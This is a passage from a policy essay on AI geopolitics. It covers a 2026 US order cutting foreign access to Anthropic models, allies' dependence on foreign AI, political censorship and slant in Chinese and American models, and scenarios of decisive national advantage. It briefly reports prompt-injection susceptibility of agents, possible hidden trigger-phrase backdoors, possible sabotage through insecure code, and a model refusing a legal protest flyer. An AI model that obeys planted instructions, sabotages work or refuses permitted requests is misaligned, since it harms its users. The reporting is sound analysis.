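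The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. In later tests, Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working attack that the Amazon researchers had got from Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says it acted because Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning.

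The order's legal basis was shaky, and two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress questioned it in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They understood the order to rely on a rule about technology that a foreign military's intelligence service might use, and they asked what evidence there was that the rule applied. They also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order stretched export controls in an unprecedented way, from transfers of technology to mere use of it. The department lifted the order within three weeks, so these questions remain open.

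Access came back in stages, and American organisations came first.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with talks continuing about others |
| September | The public, worldwide | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, begins testing it |

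In the letter of 26 June that allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised the US government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research, but made no similar promise to foreign customers.

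OpenAI had a similar but milder experience, without an export order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, each with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI writes in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the release at the government's request, and that this process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from groups including "global partners who need them". After the limits ended in early July, a White House official told reporters that OpenAI had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That is formally correct, since an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. But the request came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models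 off the market, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse.

### What allies lost

British officials spent days asking Washington for an exemption. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries at once. The European Commission had been discussing access for ENISA with Anthropic, but now had to negotiate with the White House, according to TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO was among the organisations that lost access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, protested that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, 2026).

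In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) quotes the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known they were dependent "but never really felt" it.

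The immediate damage was slightly smaller than this suggests. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time for a hospital to reorganise itself around a model. Customers went back to the models they had been using the week before. Organisations that were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems had more to lose, because attacks continue even when defenders lose a tool.

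The cost of a cut-off depends on how soon a customer can switch and how good the replacement is. Suppose AI is worth *v* a day to a customer, the cut-off lasts *d* days, switching takes *s* days, and the replacement is a fraction *q* as useful as the original. If the customer gets nothing until it has switched, it loses

loss = v × [s + (1 − q)(d − s)]

A hospital group that saves €10 million a year with AI would lose about €27,000 a day if it were cut off and had no replacement, or about €520,000 over 19 days. If it took five days to switch to a model 80 per cent as useful, it would lose about €214,000, nearly two-thirds of it in those five days. If the replacement were ready in advance, the loss would be about €104,000. If the cut-off were permanent, the quality of the replacement would matter most, because the hospitals would lose €2 million every year even after switching.

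A backup supplier is therefore a cheap way to protect ordinary office work, where *q* is high. It protects cyber defence much less well, because open models are furthest behind there. An average also does not show the worst case, which is an attack during the cut-off.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that data centres on European soil would not stop Washington from switching off an American service, as European governments have sometimes hoped they would. Local data centres would help with privacy and might give a government some bargaining power. The council, which advises the French government, points to Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States sanctioned Guillou in 2025, and the judge can no longer use American digital services, wherever the servers are. The council nevertheless thinks a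 large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting is unlikely.

### How far a government can press its own laboratory

A foreign customer might hope that the developer would resist the US government. Anthropic has fought it harder than any other leading laboratory, so its dispute with the Pentagon is a fair test of how realistic that hope is.

Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, and in March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given to an American firm. Anthropic sued.

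The government had made the designations under two different laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, because the laws differ, but they suggest that an American laboratory can win against its government on free speech and lose on national security.

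The appeals court's majority accepted the US government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. If that is a good reason for the Pentagon to distrust an American company, the Polish and South Korean defence ministries have a stronger one, because their governments have no authority over the company.

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court for months, but it obeyed the June order within hours because it had little choice. Even if a laboratory challenged such an order and eventually won, its foreign customers would be without service in the meantime.

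### If China led

If the best model were Chinese and people in other countries used it over the internet, as they now use Claude, Beijing would have at least as much power over the service as Washington has today.

China already has the legal tools to restrict AI exports. Since August 2020, its list of technologies that need an export licence has included some kinds of AI, including the personalised recommendation methods TikTok depends on. Officials added those methods while the US government was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, giving themselves a say in the sale. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with export rules.

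China has also been willing to use export controls in other industries. In October 2025 it announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended the rule a month later, after talks with the United States.

As of this June, China had not blocked foreign access to a Chinese model as Washington did with Fable 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the American order as the first export control to target specific AI models. The two countries' records do differ, but China has had less to gain from withholding a model because it has not yet had one that others could not replace.

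A Chinese laboratory would also find it harder to resist such an order. Anthropic could criticise its government publicly on the day of the order, members of Congress could demand the evidence, and a court could rule against the Pentagon. Chinese companies have no comparable way to defy Beijing on national security. In Farrell and Newman's terms, China has fewer domestic obstacles to using a chokepoint, although the American obstacles did not prevent the service from being cut off in June.

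Users of Chinese AI are protected from being cut off today because so much of it is open-weight. An outside country's risk depends more on how it gets its AI than on who made it.

| What the outsider uses | Could Washington stop it? | Could Beijing stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An American model, over the internet | Yes, within hours | No |
| A Chinese model, over the internet | Not directly | Yes |
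| Chinese weights it has already downloaded | No | No |
| The next Chinese open model | It can slow the work by restricting chips | Yes, by forbidding publication |
| New American-designed chips to run any model | Yes | No |

A firm cut off from new releases could keep using its existing copy, but it would have to fix newly discovered security problems itself.

If China led in models but not in chips, other countries would have two governments to worry about, because American chip rules also affect Chinese models.

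### America's own dependence

American politicians have begun to worry about their own country's reliance on Chinese AI. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Startups and large firms are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool.

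The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

Beijing cannot disable a copy of a Chinese model running on DoorDash's computers, so the worry is not quite the same as Europe's. But a developer could still train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances, for instance by writing subtly insecure code, and users might not notice. A company that has built its products around one family of models could also find that the next version is never released or is no longer free.

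The second danger is more serious if removal really takes years. Some customers have programs that only send questions to a model, and replacing it can be as simple as changing one line of code. Replacement is much harder for customers that have retrained the model on their own data, tested it for a regulator and built other software around its quirks. The chairs' estimate is more plausible for these customers.

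The report suggests that the dependence argument is widely shared. Even the United States, which has the world's best models and most of its AI chips, is afraid of relying on foreign models that it can copy, inspect and keep. A European ministry that rents a closed American model can do none of those things. The report's recommendations could also affect companies abroad. A Korean or Polish company that works for the US government might have to remove Chinese models from that work and lose the fallback that open weights provide.

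### "It was only for three weeks"

People who find the dependence argument overblown point out that the June episode lasted only nineteen days, less than many strikes, and that customers lost only the newest product. Anyone who predicted that the episode would permanently divide the world into those with frontier AI and those without was wrong.

But some foreigners waited much longer. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA in early June, just before the order. ENISA began testing it only in September, when Anthropic already had a newer version, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get that newer version before its release either, although comparable American organisations did. No known government order required this,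 and Anthropic has not explained it. British officials fear that American laboratories are becoming protectionist, but one missed test is weak evidence of a policy, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier.

The order may also have ended quickly partly because it was poorly targeted. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so American companies lost the models too and had good reason to complain. A developer that could check nationality could shut out only foreigners, and there would be less pressure at home to end the ban. The partial return of Mythos 5 worked somewhat like this, since the government drew up a list that included American organisations while most others waited.

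Washington has left its policy unsettled since then. In July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to decide which companies get the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. By October the administration had still not published its framework for vetting models, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was unclear whether the framework lets companies share models with foreign governments. For a hospital deciding whether to sign a five-year contract, this uncertainty may be worse than the 19 days were.

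### The price of saying no

Cutting off customers is bad for business. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said foreign buyers might take the order to mean "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school told Nolan that control gives the United States more leverage now but encourages allies to need it less later.

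The US administration wants the world to run on American technology, which is a good reason to expect cut-offs to be rare. That reason is weaker, though, because the same administration still ordered the cut-off in June.

Commercial self-interest protects outsiders least when they most need protection. A government loses the most business by refusing to sell when customers can easily go elsewhere, but that is also when the refusal hurts them least. If the frontier premium becomes very large, customers will come back however badly they have been treated, so the fear of losing business will restrain the supplier much less.

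### What allies could withhold in return

The United States cannot make frontier AI alone. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines contain German optics. Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of the memory used with them. The German Marshall Fund argues that no credible export-control system for frontier AI can work without such countries. Earlier theorists of interdependence, whom Farrell and Newman were writing against, would have expected this, because they thought that most countries in a complicated network depend on each other and can threaten each other.

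This leverage works slowly, whereas the Commerce Department's letter took effect the same afternoon. If the Netherlands stopped delivering machines, factories that already have them would go on making chips, and American developers might not feel a shortage for a year or more. Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean companies would suffer first. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over where they go.

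Threats over chips are therefore more useful for negotiating a long-term guarantee of access than for responding to a sudden cut-off. Britain and the EU lobbied in June, but no ally is publicly known to have threatened to withhold equipment. Allies might be taken more seriously if they agreed in advance on what they would do together. Kenya, Peru and most other countries have no such equipment to withhold and would depend on a deal negotiated by others.

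Countries that rely on foreign AI can still benefit from competition between suppliers. If their main fear is losing access, the gap between first and second place may matter more to them than which country is first. If the best Chinese model is three months behind the best American one, neither government gains much by refusing to supply Indonesia, which can go to the other. If the gap grows to two years, the leader can ask for a great deal in return for access, such as money, votes at the United Nations or a ban on its rival's equipment. Competition would not protect access if both governments restricted the same abilities. They might well do that with models that are good at breaking into computers, since each would want to keep such tools from criminals and from the other's allies.

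## Do models carry the politics of the country that built them?

Even a country that never loses access to foreign AI may worry about the answers it gets. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe asking a Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The model answered that Liu was a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

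People who object to foreign models on political grounds may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Withholding: the model leaves out facts that its home government dislikes | Bad answers to questions with known answers, and good answers to harmless questions, which rules out plain ignorance |
| Slant: the model leans towards its makers' outlook | Different answers when only the country in the question changes, or when models from different countries get the same question in the same language |
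| Loyalty: the model would act for its home state against its user | Worse help on tasks where helping the user would hurt that state, and only on those |

A model can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre might still write excellent software for the Taiwanese army.

### What Chinese models leave out

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, generally 100 times each. They took the topics from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The results for questions in Chinese were:

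| Model | Refused to answer | Missed the key facts entirely |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | – |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The gap in refusals was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, so weak technology cannot explain most of it. Government rules are the likelier cause. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered with China's internet regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test that came out before the rules took effect, refused least. But it also had academic origins, so that comparison alone proves little.

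Users who get a refusal know that something is missing, but they may not realize it when they get an evasive or invented answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusing to reframing in Chinese models that interpret images. If text models are changing in the same way, counting refusals will increasingly understate censorship.

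CAISI, the US government's evaluator, counts how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model's answers agree with, a measure that can catch subtler distortions. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. Two months later it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

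Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", so CAISI's parent department had a stake in the results. CAISI's 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't include a censorship score, so its published censorship figures may not describe current Chinese models.

Most of these questions are about China, which someone like a nurse in Lima rarely needs to ask about. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined refusals and omissions in 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. It found some censorship everywhere, but most of it was tailored to the provider's domestic audience.

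A model's political bias can extend beyond its home country's domestic affairs. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an Estonian study that asked DeepSeek about the atrocities in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, without being asked, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". Estonians have good reason to be more concerned about that response than about DeepSeek's failure to answer a question about a Chinese dissident.

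### The maker or the language?

CAISI's results suggest that the maker's country matters much more in Chinese than in English. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. Switching from an American model to DeepSeek therefore adds two or three percentage points in English and nine or ten in Chinese, so a Malaysian who asks in Chinese is more likely to notice the difference than a Kenyan who asks in English.

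Whether a model refuses depends more on who made it than on the language used. Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger.

The language of a question can strongly affect the tone of the answer, even when the model is American. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. A second model rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. Human raters agreed about 75 per cent of the time for the older GPT-3.5, and were split evenly on questions unrelated to China.

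The likely reason is that models learn their Chinese partly from Chinese state media. In a large open collection of training text, Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared long passages with articles scripted or selected by the state. These made up only 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, but the share reached 24 per cent among those mentioning particular leaders or political institutions. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 more state-scripted articles, it gave a friendlier answer about China than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time.

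The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more favorably models tended to describe its government in the local language compared with English. A user in Vietnam or Turkmenistan may therefore get some of their own government's propaganda from an American model, and changing which country leads in AI would do little to prevent that.

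A smaller audit of DeepSeek fits this pattern. The model's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points, according to the fact-checking site StopFake.

### The makers' outlook

Researchers used to look for slant by giving models political questionnaires, but the answers can change with the wording. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) instead made ordinary requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

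American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese, which were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison changes both the maker and the language, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences when they looked at each separately.

Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok towards figures associated with progressive causes, and Alibaba's Qwen looked more international than Baidu's model, which seemed aimed at the home market. People outside the United States who choose an American model are therefore also choosing between different American outlooks.

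Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, investigated when national preferences enter a model. Developers first train a model to predict text and then, in *post-training*, teach it to behave like an assistant. Bladon and Bent compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training by having them choose between countries in scenarios covering 28 pairs. Post-training shifted six of the seven towards the developer's country or region. The French model, Mistral, came to favour France only when the questions were in French.

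Seven models are a small sample, but the result is compatible with what Waight and colleagues found. State media in the training text can make a model's answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, while post-training moves them towards the developers' country.

American models have a foreign-policy slant of their own. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that varied which foreign power endorsed a policy without changing the policy's text. When asked for just a number, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated policies lower if China or Russia endorsed them than if the United States or the European Union did.

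It could be reasonable to consider who endorses a proposal, since Russian support for a cybercrime treaty may well be evidence about the treaty. But how much weight to give that support is a political judgement, and an official in Jakarta might not share the judgement built into an American model. If the official uses that model to compare Chinese and European offers to build a port, the model could rate the Chinese offer lower because it is Chinese.

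### Tiananmen and Gaza

Chinese chatbots typically decline to say what the Chinese army did in Beijing on 4 June 1989. A comparable factual question about Gaza is how many people the war there has killed, and American chatbots usually answer it with the local health ministry's count and an account of the disputes about it. This comparison does not support the claim, sometimes made by defenders of Chinese models, that American ones are just as evasive about Gaza as Chinese ones are about Tiananmen.

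When asked whether Israel committed genocide, American chatbots tend to hedge by setting out the case for each side. The question is legal as well as factual. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which the Israeli and American governments deny. An even-handed answer can anger people on both sides, but users still see the accusation and the evidence for it.

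The hedging could still reflect a slant. A fair test would be to ask the same model whether China has committed genocide against the Uyghurs, as the US government declared in 2021. If the model hedged about Gaza but not about Xinjiang, its answers would match Washington's position. The endorsement experiment makes this double standard plausible but did not test for it.

American models do refuse some political requests, although not mainly to protect their own government. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models, most of them American, for the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Researchers asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14 per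 cent of those about five freer countries.

In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five for one against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material.

The researchers sent these requests from Australia, where such flyers are legal. An American model could therefore refuse to help a Thai exile in Sydney make a flyer that is legal there but would break Thailand's law against insulting the king. The board used few prompts and could not tell why the models refused. But an American model that served its own government would be unlikely to be more willing to attack the American president than the Chinese one.

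On outlook, American and Chinese models differ mostly in which way they lean. On political facts about China, the gap is so large that it is almost a difference in kind. It also seems to have a different cause, since Chinese law requires developers to suppress certain content. American law has no equivalent, but Calvert notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions". If a government decides what counts as a distortion, it could use such a policy to favour its own version of events.

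If China took the lead in AI, its models might not bring all this censorship with them. Kimi scores low in Spanish and Arabic, as one would expect when its maker has to satisfy both foreign customers and a censor at home. But a company whose model had no serious rival would have less reason to worry about annoying those customers.

### Would a model act for its home state?

The evidence for loyalty is much weaker. The most suggestive result comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 per cent of ordinary tests. The figure rose to 27 per cent when the code was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line than sabotage, though sabotage could produce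 the same pattern.

*PowerBench* (2026) comes closer to testing loyalty by giving 24 models requests that would shift power from one party to another, with the user and the target on opposite sides of the rivalry between the United States and China. A loyal model should be most reluctant to help against targets from its own country. The models took sides more than chance would explain, but American and Chinese models both protected American targets least.

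CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. This is a good reason not to let such an agent read a ministry's email. But a criminal or an American spy could exploit the same weakness, so it is not evidence of pro-Beijing bias.

None of these tests could rule out behavior that was deliberately built into a model and is triggered only by a secret phrase. And if a model's home government can order the developer to hand over the questions a ministry has asked it, that government can benefit even if the model's answers don't favor it.

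### Can users remove the politics?

Anyone who can download a model can try to retrain it. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to remove the model's censorship. Security agencies worry that people can remove an open model's refusals, but the same freedom is useful to a historian in Taipei who wants to ask about censored topics.

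A hosted service can add filters on top of the model. Pan and Xu found, for example, that Ernie Bot's website sometimes erased a whole conversation. A user who downloads the model and runs it privately avoids those filters but keeps whatever the developer trained into it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its answers.

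Slant is harder to remove than refusals, because someone first has to notice it. An Estonian retraining a Chinese model would think to check its answers about Bucha, but might not check those about a port in Sri Lanka. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, tested DeepSeek-R1 in the official app, on another company's servers and in smaller "uncensored" versions on the group's own computers. In all three, it found traces of official "guidance", such as an emphasis on preferred facts and interpretations.

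Choosing between models is easier and works well for individuals. A journalist in Nairobi can ask an American, a Chinese and a French model the same question about Taiwan and compare the answers. People do this less often when the model is hidden inside a search box or a school's homework helper. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies that build products on Chinese models may unknowingly pass on Chinese censorship.

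Models may also differ less than their makers' politics would suggest, because they learn from much of the same text and developers train on rival models' answers. The shared lean in *PowerBench* could be an example. This similarity makes it less important whether the United States or China leads, but it doesn't help people whose views are rare in the shared text. A Quechua speaker in Peru may get equally poor answers about local politics from American and Chinese models.

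### When one model answers for a whole country

These protections weaken if most people in a country rely on the same model. Readers of several biased newspapers can notice when the papers contradict each other. If journalists, teachers and civil servants all use one model, the same omission can appear in news, lessons and official reports, with little to contradict it. Buyl and colleagues warn that a few dominant models could shift the outlook of everything a society writes. Pan and Xu expect the people who know least about a subject to be harmed most, because they are looking for basic facts and cannot tell what is missing.

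A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change the model's answers for everyone overnight. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and reversed it. South Africans had no say in either change. A developer can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded, so a country that depends on one model might be safer with a Chinese model on its own machines than with a less censored American one that runs only on its developer's.

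Some governments want a national model for this reason. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4 generated answers saying that Japan and South Korea dispute the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls. These answers contradicted the South Korean government's position that there is no dispute, and helped spur Korean efforts to build their own models.

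GPT-4's answer was accurate, since Japan does claim the islets. Training a Korean model to deny the dispute would hide a fact from users on the South Korean government's behalf, much as happens with Chinese models and Taiwan. But South Koreans have a free press that can point this out, and they can vote against the government responsible, whereas they have no vote in the United States or China.

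## Would American or Chinese dominance be worse for everyone else?

Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither the United States nor China, asked why a foreigner should fear a Chinese AGI more than an American one. The post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the dangers of AI. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party and USG for the US government.) Tomás B. accepted for the sake of argument that an AGI would serve the national interest of the great power that built it.

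The post, from April of that year, drew 87 comments. The commenters disagreed partly because they had different amounts of power in mind. A country whose AI is a few months ahead can overcharge its foreign customers or cut them off. Many commenters were thinking of a country that nobody could resist, in which case outsiders would be choosing who ruled them.

### What "decisive" means

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A country has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other things is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A country could have this advantage without ever using it. But because the domination must be complete, the country would have to be able to overcome all the others together, including those with nuclear weapons. The closest any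 country has come was probably the American monopoly on atomic bombs, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Even then, the United States had few bombs and no realistic way to occupy the Soviet Union.

Dominating a single country takes a much smaller lead than dominating the world. The United States overthrew Iraq's government in 2003 with an ordinary military lead, and China could probably overpower the Philippine navy with the ships it already has. An American or Chinese lead in AI could therefore be decisive against most other countries individually long before it was large enough to dominate everyone.

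### Could either country get that far?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage" and that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the world. Such predictions usually assume that AI will take over AI research. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that the country with the best AI would then improve it fastest, so its lead would keep growing until no one could resist it.

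Forethought describes a route that needs no weapons. Economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. But if AGI and robots could do every kind of work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, which Forethought represents with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

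where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose k is 0.05 and two economies start at 2 and 1. At first they grow by about 10 and 5 per cent a year. After five years the larger is three times the size of the smaller, and after nine years it is 11 times the size. In the tenth year the formula reaches infinity, so it can only describe the run-up to some physical limit.

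Forethought raises several objections to its own argument. One is that countries that trade with each other grow together, so a leader would need more than half of the world's output before it could outgrow all the others, and the United States has about a quarter. But Britain's economy grew about eightfold relative to the rest of the world's during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States around 70 per cent of world output.

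The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and a German factory could use them to build robots for Germany. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A reader's reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* objects that leaks and spying happen at a human pace. If the leader progressed 100 times as fast as today, a secret that reached its rival a year late would be behind by a century of progress at today's pace. But the rival would also have AI spies and engineers, so theft might speed up too.

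*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, used 4,000 simulations of a leading and a following bloc to test when a temporary lead becomes permanent. Each simulation used random values for factors such as how quickly technology leaks and how much developers learn from putting AI to use. The two blocs were returning to parity in about a fifth of the runs. In half of them, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

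This does not mean that such a gap has a 50 per cent chance of happening, because the share of runs that reach it depends on the range Sytsma chose for one of the random values. That value determines whether a lead in technology feeds on itself, and it did in about five runs out of eight. The hundredfold gap appeared in 1,942 of those roughly 2,500 runs, but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether better AI speeds up AI research faster than others can copy the results. There is little sign of this so far, as the gap between American and Chinese models has generally narrowed in 2026.

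Sytsma also simulated attempts to hold the leader back, such as restricting its access to chips, once it was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest package of measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology but only 12 per cent of those with it. If AI proves to be self-reinforcing, countries that wait to see who is winning will probably act too late.

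### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Even a hundredfold advantage in income does not by itself let one country dominate another. The American economy is very roughly a thousand times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot safely invade. The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to make this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that to dominate a nuclear-armed country, the owner of an AGI would have to destroy all of that country's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop practically all of them from reaching their targets.

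Suppose an attacker has to hit 200 submarines, launchers and bunkers and has a 99 per cent chance with each. If the chances are independent, it hits all of them only 13 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each, it would succeed 82 per cent of the time, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of losing a city. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so the attacker would not know these figures with any confidence. The defender could also add decoys, keep bombers in the air or smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country, which would get round even a perfect missile shield.

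Fearon expects manufacturing to be another source of delay. An AGI might design a brilliant drone swarm in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build the production lines, make the drones and train an army to use them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, similarly says that scientific breakthroughs need physical experiments, which take time.

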